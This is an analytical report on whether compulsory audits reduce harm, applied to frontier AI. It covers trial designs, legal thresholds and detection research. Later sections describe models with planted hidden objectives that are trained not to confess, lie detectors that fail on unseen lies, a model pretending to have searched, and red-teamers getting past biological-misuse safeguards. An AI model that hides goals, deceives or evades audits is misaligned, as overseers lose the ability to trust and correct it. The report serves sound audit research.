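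Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. In villages that had not been promised an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that had, a difference of 8.5 points (p = 0.058). When smaller works such as culverts were included, the difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). In one version of the analysis, the effect on roads was only 4.8 points, so its size is uncertain.

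The engineers finished before the final round of audits, when auditors had visited only one village in each subdistrict. Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the ones not yet audited, so most of the improvement seems to have come from expecting an audit.

Even in villages certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults that could not have supported a prosecution. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. An AI developer might similarly improve what it expects an auditor to test and neglect the rest.

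Since 2003, Brazil has used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others drawn in the same lotteries that had been audited before. A past audit reduced corruption by about 8% and raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by 20%.

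In a 2017 version of the paper, Avis and colleagues also estimate that in municipalities with a local AM radio station, each audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. They found no such effect in places without local media. Auditing one town doesn't correct another's accounts, so the most likely explanation is that mayors heard about the nearby audits and feared they would be next. Using a model, the researchers attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption from audits to fear of legal penalties.

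The Brazilian outcome measure is weaker than Olken's because it relies on what the auditors themselves found. A mayor who had learned to hide corruption would look honest. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it.

### How far the results carry over to AI

These experiments are good evidence that some compulsory audits cause improvements. The estimated reductions in injuries, injury costs, corruption and missing money range from about 4% to 30%. All are much smaller than the 92% reduction in insurance claims that the UK government credited to Cyber Essentials, or the fourfold reduction in hacks among audited DeFi projects. The fields differ, so the gap doesn't prove that selection produced the larger figures, but it is a reason to doubt them.

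Most of the individual results are also less certain than they sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new causal effect. The finding that Gujarat's auditors became more truthful easily meets that threshold, but the falls in injuries in California, pollution in Gujarat and missing money in Indonesia do not. These three results are more convincing together, because the experiments took place in different countries and measured harm in different ways.

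Inspectors in these studies knew what to look for. A safety inspector can compare a machine with a written rule, and an engineer can measure the particles in a chimney. An AI evaluator may not know which dangerous behaviour to test for, or how to trigger it, so even an honest and well-paid one could miss the main hazard. Gujarat's reforms would help most where AI evaluators already have good tests but also have a reason to report the results too favourably.

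Penalties may be an even bigger difference. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and Brazilian mayors risked prosecution, but the six American AI companies' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary. Embarrassment might replace some of the legal threat, but only if the findings become public. It did so in Indonesia, where prosecutions were rare.

The earlier studies also covered hundreds or thousands of fairly similar sites that stayed in business for years. Levine and colleagues found signs that California's inspections were still reducing injuries five years later. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so repairs to one version last only if the developer carries them over to the next.

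### A lottery for AI audits

An experiment could randomize AI audits without leaving any frontier model untested. Every model could get the same basic evaluation, roughly equivalent to AAL-1, and a lottery could decide which ones get further auditing.

| What the lottery decides | Groups | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Basic evaluation only, or a deeper audit (AAL-2) as well | Whether deeper audits reduce harm |
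| Auditor | One the developer chooses and pays, or one drawn from an approved pool and paid by a common fund | Whether the developer's control makes audits less effective |
| Second check | An auditor who knows that another team may repeat the work, or one who doesn't expect it | Whether checking makes auditors more accurate |

Running the draws separately would avoid the problem in Gujarat, where researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes. Drawing auditors at random from a pool would also allow a fair comparison between auditors, which Landsman and colleagues could not make with their DeFi data. But there are few frontier releases, so a first trial should probably randomize only the depth of the audit.

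The unit of assignment would be a planned release. A developer would register each model it intended to release, have the basic evaluation done, and then learn the result of the draw while it still had time to work on safety. The model would stay in its group even if the developer later changed, delayed or cancelled it. Each draw should be independent of the last, because if audited and unaudited releases alternated, a developer could save its riskiest model for an unaudited turn.

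Some deeper audits examine the whole company, including its security and its rules for internal use. These would affect all of a developer's models, so the lottery would have to assign them by developer instead of by model, and there are far fewer developers. Olken faced a similar problem because an audit in one village might have worried officials in the next, so he gave all the study villages in a subdistrict the same assignment.

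Serious incidents are too rare to be the trial's main outcome. The researchers should instead count the serious failures that an independent team finds in a fixed amount of testing, say three and nine months after registration. The team would test every model in the same way, using tests that neither developers nor auditors had seen. A model not yet released would score zero, because the public could not be exposed to its faults, so the trial would credit audits that stop or delay a dangerous release. The researchers would count harm from internal use separately. They should also include some tests outside the audit's scope, to detect whether problems have shifted there, as Olken saw when officials hired their relatives.

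The trial should also measure the downsides of audits. Levine and colleagues checked whether inspections had reduced jobs and sales. Equivalent measures for AI include months of delay and how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Developers and auditors would know about the audit, but the people who measure the outcome could be blinded to it. Testers would access every model through the same interface, and a separate panel would judge the severity of incidents from files with any mention of an audit removed. For this to work, developers would have to wait until the tests were over before announcing that they had passed a deep audit. Urgent dangers would still be reported straight to the developer and the authorities.

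**Registration.** Before the first draw, the researchers would publish the rules for which models qualify, the odds of selection, the main outcome, the test dates and the planned analysis. They would also state how they will treat refusals and cancelled releases. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and report the most favorable. The draw should be public, as it is in Brazil. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that compare people given access to an AI model with others, but its advice to fix the model version and monitor compliance would apply here too.

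### Is it ethical to withhold a deeper audit?

The comparison group would still get the basic evaluation. As long as there are too few auditors to cover every release, some models will not get an in-depth audit, no matter who chooses them. OSHA also could not inspect every workplace on its list, so it used a lottery, according to *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014). The study cost only about $153,000 because it relied on existing records.

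A regulator might prefer to send its scarce auditors to the most dangerous models, and OSHA's experience partly supports this. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the most to gain. But their estimate relies on data from the agency's inspection lottery. Without some random inspections, an agency can't easily tell which workplaces would benefit from a visit and which are merely dangerous.

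A lottery for AI audits could still make exceptions. If the basic evaluation found signs of a catastrophic danger, the model would get a deep audit without entering the draw. The result would then apply only to models without such signs. The organisers could also give more capable models a higher chance of a deep audit, as long as the analysts compared each model only with others that had the same odds. If a serious danger appeared later in the comparison group, auditors should step in, even though this would make the estimated benefit of deep audits smaller.

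Some people will find it unacceptable to leave any frontier model without a deep audit. They could still support the other two lotteries, in which every model gets one.

### What if developers refuse?

A law could require developers to take part in the trial. If the trial is voluntary, the organisers should ask for consent before assigning developers to groups at random. Developers that refuse would then be in neither group, so the comparison would remain fair, but it would provide little evidence about developers that avoid audits.

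Refusals after the draw are more damaging, but a trial can still work despite some of them if researchers keep measuring the outcome. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues tried to measure pollution at all the plants anyway, because the worst polluters might be the least likely to file. Researchers in an AI trial could likewise measure the outcome for any released model that outsiders can access, even if its developer had refused the audit.

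Developers may also worry about leaks or about an auditor who works for a competitor. An approved pool of auditors bound by the same confidentiality rules would help, and each developer could exclude auditors with a conflict of interest before the draw. Developers should not be able to reject an auditor after the draw just for being strict.

### When the threat changes the comparison group

If any release might be drawn for a deep audit, every developer has a reason to prepare, including those whose models are not drawn. Suppose 10 out of 100 models would have a serious failure without a lottery. The chance of an audit reduces this to 8, and an actual audit reduces it to 6. Comparing audited models with those that were not drawn shows only 2 failures prevented per hundred, although the full benefit is 4. The Brazilian study has the same limitation, since every eligible municipality knew it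 might be audited.

Announcing the results of the draw early reduces the problem, because developers that aren't selected for an audit have less reason to keep preparing for one. To measure the effect of the threat of an audit, the organisers could also randomise the odds, telling some developers that their releases have a 10% chance of a deep audit and others that theirs have a 70% chance. Comparing all releases between the two groups, audited or not, would capture the effect of preparation as well as the audits.

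Avis and colleagues describe how Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Developers can also apply lessons from an audit to their other models. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* sets out a way to measure such spillovers from OSHA's lottery by examining injuries at uninspected workplaces that are near an inspected one or belong to the same company. An AI trial could compare the next releases from developers just selected for an audit with those from developers just passed over. If the selected developers' next models were also safer, a simple comparison of audited and unaudited releases would understate the audits' effect.

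## Using legal thresholds and start dates as comparisons

A law can partly substitute for assigning audits by lottery if it determines who is audited by a rule, such as a start date or revenue threshold, instead of leaving the choice to developers. The groups this creates are less alike than groups chosen by lottery, so analysts need an extra assumption about what would have happened without the law.

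### British companies that could drop their audits

Before 2004, British private companies with a turnover above £1 million generally had to pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. In 2004 the government raised the threshold to £5.6 million. Thousands of companies could now drop their audits, but some kept them.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used this change to separate what an audit does for a company from what choosing one reveals about the company. A lender may value an audit because somebody has checked the accounts. The lender may also take a company's decision to pay for an optional audit as a sign that it probably has little to hide. Companies couldn't send that signal while the law required all of them to have an audit.

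Companies that kept their audits gave lenders the same assurance as before, but their credit ratings rose. Lennox and Pittman attribute the rise to the new signal that keeping an audit sent. The ratings of companies that dropped their audits fell, because these companies both lost the assurance and sent a bad signal.

We could work out how much of that fall came from lost assurance if we also assume that lenders had judged the average company correctly before the change. Learning which companies wanted audits should then have left the average rating where it was. Suppose 60% of companies kept their audits and gained 2 rating points on average, while the other 40% lost 5. The gains average 1.2 points across all companies (0.6 × 2), so to balance them, the signal must have lowered the rating of each company that dropped its audit by an average of 3 points (1.2 ÷ 0.4). The remaining 2 points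 of the fall are the value of the lost assurance.

The signal that helps a lender choose between companies is the same selection effect that a legislator has to remove to find out what audits cause. Credit ratings also measure what lenders believe, so the study is evidence that voluntary audits are informative, not that they prevent errors in the accounts.

### Laws and pledges that change who gets an AI audit

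AI rules are moving in the opposite direction, from voluntary audits towards compulsory ones. The table lists five recent sources of variation.

| Rule | Covers | What changes | When | Possible comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Model evaluations and reports of serious incidents; later, the European Commission can inspect models, restrict sales and impose fines | Duties from August 2025, Commission powers from August 2026 | Models just below the threshold |
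| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; no compulsory audit | January 2026 | Frontier developers with lower revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours; no compulsory audit | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with lower revenue |
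| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two thresholds | Incident reports within 72 hours, then safety frameworks and annual independent audits for large developers | In force January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with lower revenue; large developers that already have audits |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An outside auditor, an internal safety team and minimum standards for controls | 31 December 2026 for the auditor and team, 31 January 2027 for the standards | Microsoft and Amazon |

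*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the California and New York laws and gives California's thresholds and reporting deadline. New York later amended its law to use the same thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

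These measures change different things. In Europe, the duty to evaluate the most powerful models came a year before the Commission's powers to enforce it, so comparing the months before and after August 2026 would measure the effect of enforcement, not of evaluations. A study of California's law would measure the effect of transparency rules. Only the Illinois law and the White House accord directly add outside auditors.

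### Comparing changes over time

Difference-in-differences compares the change in harm in a group that becomes subject to audits with the change in a group that doesn't:

effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

For example, a researcher could study Illinois's audits by comparing large frontier developers with those whose revenue is below $500 million. Suppose an outside team sends every developer's models the same 100 dangerous requests in 2027 and again in 2029. Large developers' models comply with 10 requests in the first year and 6 in the second, while smaller developers' models comply with 14 and then 12. The number fell by 4 for large developers and by 2 for smaller ones, so the estimated effect of the audits is that models comply with 2 fewer dangerous requests per 100.

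The two groups can start at different levels because the method subtracts any constant difference between them, including a constant difference in carefulness. The St James's Place result was hard to interpret because there was no such comparison group.

The key assumption is that harm in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. In the notation of potential outcomes:

E[Y₀ after − Y₀ before | covered] = E[Y₀ after − Y₀ before | not covered]

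This comparison assumes that the groups' failure rates would have kept moving together without the law, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the rates moved together before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. For example, large AI developers might add new abilities to their models faster than small ones, which could raise their failure rate and offset a reduction from audits.

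The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured as counts or proportions. In the example, smaller developers' failures fell by 2, or one-seventh. If large developers' failures would also have fallen by one-seventh without audits, they would have dropped from 10 to 8.6, and the audits prevented 2.6 failures instead of 2. Because the same data can produce either estimate, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

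A second comparison would include only large developers and reverse the British study. Some of these developers will already have outside audits in 2027, so the Illinois law will change little for them. Others will start in 2028 because the law requires it. If the second group's models improve more than the first group's, the new audits are a plausible reason.

Illinois will help researchers identify the two groups. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that do. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

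But developers that already have audits chose to have them, and may have been improving faster to begin with. Their voluntary audits may also have tested the models themselves, while the Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer complies with the statute.

### Comparing developers just above and just below a threshold

A regression discontinuity compares cases on either side of a legal threshold. If X is a developer's revenue and c is $500 million, the effect at the threshold is:

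lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average harm as revenue approaches $500 million from above, where the law requires audits, and the second is the average harm as revenue approaches the same point from below. A developer with revenue of $510 million should be much like one with $490 million, apart from its legal duties. The key assumption is that average harm would change smoothly with revenue if the law had no threshold.

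The three American states use the same revenue threshold, so a developer that crosses it takes on several duties at once. A difference in harm could come from California's rules, New York's rules or Illinois's audits.

The different start dates can help separate the effect of audits from that of safety frameworks. California and New York will both require frameworks throughout 2027. Illinois's framework rule starts in January 2028, along with its audits, but adds little for developers that already follow the other two states' rules, so the audits will be the main new duty at the threshold that year. If models just above the threshold failed 1 percentage point less often than those just below it in 2027, and 4 percentage points less often after the audits started, the audits would account for about 3 of those 4 points.

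The method needs many developers near the threshold, and there are hardly any. A developer falls under the audit rule only if it has also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and few companies with revenue near $500 million can afford to do that. Illinois also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so an AI laboratory within a large technology company is far above the threshold. Researchers would learn little about Google or Meta even from a good estimate at $500 million.

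Developers can also choose which side of a threshold to be on. A growing company is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million, but it could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developers most afraid of an auditor did this, careless companies would be overrepresented just below the threshold, and audits would look more effective than they are. The Illinois law makes this harder by counting operations used for later fine-tuning as well as those used for the original training. An unusual cluster of models just below the threshold would still suggest that developers were avoiding audits.

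Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has more models near it, because it is ten times lower, but it determines less strictly which models have extra duties. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks those duties address, and the Commission can apply the duties to a model below it. So the analyst would have to divide the jump in harm at the threshold by the jump in the share of models with the extra duties, as with any other instrument. Since those duties also cover cyber security and incident reporting, the result would reflect the combined effect of all of them.

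### Comparing auditors who happened to be free

Auditors differ in how much they demand. If each new model goes to whichever auditor is available, developers with strict auditors should resemble those with lenient ones. A researcher can then use the difference between auditors to estimate the effect of what they require, such as repairs before release:

effect of a required repair = (harm with strict auditors − harm with lenient auditors) ÷ (share repaired with strict auditors − share repaired with lenient auditors)

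Suppose strict auditors require repairs to 60% of models and lenient ones to 30%. Later, 12% of the models that went to strict auditors have a serious failure, compared with 18% of those that went to lenient ones. Dividing the 6-point drop in failures by the 0.3 difference in repair rates gives 20, so each extra repair reduces the chance of a serious failure by 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to models that a strict auditor would send back and a lenient one would pass.

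With many auditors, the researcher would calculate an auditor's strictness for a given model from the other models that auditor examined. Otherwise a dangerous model would make its own auditor look strict, and strictness would seem to cause harm.

The key assumption is that an auditor's availability is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. It fails if specialists get the most worrying models or if a developer can wait for a lenient auditor to become free. The division also assumes that strict auditors reduce harm only by requiring more repairs, and that they would require repairs to every model that a lenient auditor would. If strict auditors also give better advice on monitoring, the estimated effect of repairs will include the benefit of that advice.

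AI developers currently have too much control for this design to work. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, and recommend standard terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. The Illinois law forbids developers from having a financial interest in their auditor or making payment depend on the result, but developers still choose the auditor.

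A better setting would be a government testing institute, or an approved pool of auditors, that assigns each model to the next free team. Whoever assigns the models would need to record which teams were free when each one arrived, so that researchers could detect exceptions to this rule. Because every model would be audited, this design could show whether stricter auditing helps, but not how auditing compares with no auditing.

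### When one state's law applies everywhere

Comparing harm in Illinois with harm in Ohio could miss the effect of the Illinois law, because residents of both states use the same AI models. If audits under the Illinois law lead a developer to fix a model and the developer releases the fixed version everywhere, harm falls equally in both states and the comparison shows no effect.

Developers don't have to be based in Illinois for this to happen. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency.

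Comparing developers instead of places avoids part of the problem, but smaller developers may copy what audited ones learn. They may also buy audits early because they expect to cross the revenue threshold soon. Either response is a spillover, and difference-in-differences subtracts it from the benefit:

estimated effect = effect on covered developers − spillover to the comparison group

If audits prevent 4 failures per 100 requests at large developers and 1 at smaller ones, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of 3, even though the law prevented failures in both. If every developer adopted the same improvements, the estimate would be zero.

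Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event for the White House accord but didn't sign it. Both are imperfect controls because they chose not to sign, so comparing them with the signatories has the same selection problem as voluntary audits. Microsoft had also agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

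Some of the other testing is hard for researchers to see. The White House has a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. If some non-signers' models go through a demanding review under this framework, comparing signers with non-signers will understate what the accord's auditors achieve.

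Developers also help write the rules that researchers would like to treat as outside events. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, SB 315 was amended partly to address concerns from Anthropic, and the changes clarified what an audit should include. A developer has good reason to favour rules it already nearly meets. An audit under such a rule may change little at that developer, even if it would change a lot elsewhere.

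### When better reporting hides a benefit

Laws that require audits often require developers to report incidents too, so recorded incidents can rise while harm falls. Suppose large developers have 20 incidents a year and report 30% of them, or 6. A new law then halves the true number to 10 and raises the share reported to 90%. Recorded incidents rise from 6 to 9, an increase of 50%.

A comparison group can correct this if the reporting rule covers it too. Suppose smaller developers have 10 incidents both before and after the law, and the share they report also rises from 30% to 90%. Their recorded incidents triple from 3 to 9, while large developers' rise by a factor of 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 3 gives 0.5, which correctly shows that audits halved the large developers' incidents. Subtracting the increases understates the effect, giving a difference-in-differences of −3 recorded incidents (3 minus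 6) when the audits prevented 10 incidents.

The Illinois law comes close to this arrangement. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must have audits. Incentives to report still differ, because the law fines only large developers for failing to do so, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If smaller developers' reporting rose only from 30% to 60%, their recorded incidents would double. The calculation would then give 0.75 (1.5 ÷ 2), and audits that halved incidents would appear to cut them by a quarter.

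Under the White House accord, reporting and monitoring are changing at nearly the same time as auditing. The government's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord's signatories must also have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* explains that these controls should monitor models to keep them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Better monitoring will probably uncover incidents that developers would previously have missed, just as the outside auditors start work.

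### Is 2027 a usable baseline for Illinois?

The Illinois law takes effect a year before its first compulsory audits. Developers will have to report incidents under the same definition in 2027 and 2028, so the start of reporting won't coincide with the start of audits, which is an advantage over laws that introduce both together. Reporting may still rise during 2027 as developers get used to the rules, so the second half of the year should be a better baseline than the first.

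The incident reports themselves will be of little use to outside researchers because Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law. The state must publish anonymised totals, but its first report isn't due until January 2029. If the state publishes nothing earlier, that report could combine the year before the audits with the first year of audits. New York's regulator has to start annual reports a year sooner, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If those reports include incident totals, researchers might be able to separate the two years.

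Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. With a definition this narrow, the totals for both years could easily be zero.

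Developers have also known since July 2026 that audits are coming. If they prepare during 2027, that year's results will already include some of the law's benefit, just as the threat of an audit can improve the comparison group in a lottery. A comparison with early 2026 would include the effects of that preparation, but also those of the New York law and the White House accord.

The accord is the largest complication. If its six signatories meet their deadline, they will all have outside auditors before 2027 begins, so the Illinois law will replace or add to an existing audit. Comparing 2027 with 2028 could show whether a compulsory compliance audit improves on whatever the accord's auditors do, but not whether an audit is better than none. Stan reports no deadline for those auditors to finish, so some signatories may have an auditor but no completed audit for part of 2027.

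The end of the baseline is also unclear. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, but the law sets no deadline within the year for completing the audit. A developer could receive its first report in late 2028 or in 2029. Researchers should therefore record when each audit begins and ends and follow the models month by month, instead of treating all of 2028 as audited.

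The year is still worth using for large frontier developers outside the accord, if an independent team starts testing their models in early 2027. The team would repeat the same kinds of test through 2029 and include smaller frontier developers for comparison. Without such tests, there will be almost no public measure of how safe these developers' models were before the law required audits.

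## Following the steps from a finding to an avoided harm

When no fair comparison group exists, researchers can still check whether audits work in the way they are supposed to. For an audit to prevent harm by finding a flaw, six things have to be true:

1. The product has a flaw that would cause harm if nobody repaired it.
2. The flaw is within the audit's scope.
3. The auditor finds it.
4. The developer repairs it or holds the product back.
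5. The repair lasts.
6. The developer would not have repaired it in time without the audit.

Suppose auditors find 50% of a product's harmful flaws, counting any outside their scope as missed. The developer repairs 60% of the flaws the auditors find, and 80% of the repairs last. The audit then leads to lasting repairs of 24% of the harmful flaws (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). If all the flaws are equally harmful, its findings prevent at most 24% of the harm. If the developer would have repaired a third of those 24% in time without the audit, the maximum drops to 16%. It drops further if attackers switch to a flaw that remains.

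Flaws are rarely equally harmful, so each percentage should be a share of the harm, not of the number of flaws. Suppose a product has ten flaws, one of which causes 82% of the harm while the other nine cause 2% each. An auditor who finds only the nine minor flaws has found 90% of the flaws, but those nine cause 18% of the harm.

The 24% also leaves out improvements the developer makes because it expects an audit. Such improvements seem to have produced most of the benefit in Olken's Indonesian villages.

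### DeFi projects that were hacked after an audit

In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues examined 181 attacks on DeFi projects between April 2018 and April 2022. For 43 projects audited before the attack, they checked whether the audit report mentioned the flaw that the attackers used. Seven reports did. In 11 cases the auditors had looked for that kind of flaw and missed it, and the other 25 reports didn't mention it at all. Of the seven developers whose auditors had reported the flaw, two had fixed it, one had partly fixed it, three had not fixed it, and one case was unclear.

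Feng and colleagues conclude that project owners lacked urgency about security. Their sample can't show how common that is, because it contains only failures. If an auditor reports a flaw and the developer repairs it properly, attackers can't exploit it, and the project never enters the sample. The table shows two hypothetical groups of projects. Each project has one flaw, and attackers exploit every flaw that remains.

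| | Audits mostly fail | Audits mostly work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects with a flaw | 43 | 100 |
| Auditor reports the flaw | 7 (16%) | 64 (64%) |
| Developer repairs it properly | 0 of 7 | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Projects attacked | 43 | 43 |
| Attacked projects whose report mentioned the flaw | 7 | 7 |

Audits prevent no attacks in the first group and 57% in the second, but a researcher who saw only the attacked projects could not tell the two groups apart.

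The 43 cases show where audits can fail. Auditors sometimes miss flaws they are looking for, and developers sometimes ignore what auditors report. Perhaps the most worrying cases are the two flaws that attackers exploited even after developers had fixed them. The 25 unmentioned flaws are harder to interpret, because the auditor may not have looked for them or may have looked without saying so. In the more recent ack3 data, most attacks on audited projects were outside the scope of every audit the researchers found.

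To estimate how often audits succeed, researchers would also need the findings from audited projects that were never attacked. Even then, they wouldn't know how many flaws the auditors had missed.

### Planting flaws to see whether auditors find them

If researchers plant the flaws, they know how many there are and can calculate what share the auditors find. Anthropic ran a blind exercise like this in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while the team with only API access did not. With so few teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference, but the result is a reason to doubt reports of no flaws from auditors who have only API access.

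Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent audited the models, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to catch than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still.

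The calculation therefore can't rely on a single detection rate. Suppose an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, along with 20 real ones. If the auditor is as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, the product had about 25 real flaws (20 ÷ 0.8), and the auditor missed about 5. If the auditor is half as likely to find a real flaw, the product had about 50 (20 ÷ 0.4), and the auditor missed about 30. We can't tell from the test with planted flaws which estimate is right.

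Goyal and colleagues show how large this problem can be. They trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models, and scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With the most data and full access to the models' internal workings, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the detectors slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, possibly because they learned details specific to the kind they were trained on.

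Human auditors vary a lot too. In an experiment, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) measured how often 71 auditors succeeded when they tried to make an AI system misbehave. Help from an AI assistant raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the auditors never succeeded with or without it. A clean report from one of those 35 would be little evidence that the system was safe. These rates are per attempt, so they don't show what share of a system's flaws the auditors would find.

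Detection also depends on access, and readers often can't tell what access an auditor had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 0 to 2 for how fully they described different parts of the work. The average score was 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how they were chosen and paid.

### Do test results predict what happens after release?

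A flaw that testers trigger with unusual prompts may hardly ever appear in ordinary use, so fixing it may prevent little harm. Developers therefore need to know how often a model will misbehave once people are using it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, July 2026) describes a way to forecast this. The researchers took real conversations with an older model and had a newer one rewrite the last reply. An automated grader measured the share of new replies that broke the rules. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the two rates.

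The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made the forecast for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome, but they used a method they had updated after the model's release. They made the other forecasts in retrospect.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time, close to chance. Both figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the older tests measure. Across everything the researchers tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

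The simulation was less reliable at predicting how common a misbehaviour would be. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have arisen because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use, and OpenAI may be able to make it more realistic.

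Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecast with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that didn't. A developer can't know beforehand which kinds will change, so it can't use the simulation only for those.

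The simulation is also likely to miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. The method counts replies that break OpenAI's rules, whether or not those replies lead to harm.

OpenAI also used the simulation before releasing its next family of models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce prohibited sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged the rate low enough and released the model. It said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. Outsiders can hold a developer to its forecasts only if the developer keeps measuring in the same way.

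### Findings that changed a model before release

Several published cases show outside testers' findings leading to changes. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports as the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI responded by changing the products, retraining some of the filters that screen conversations, and improving how it enforced its policies. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and its attempts set off many warnings.

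The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But CAISI found the flaws in the released product, so this doesn't show an audit making a product safer before launch.

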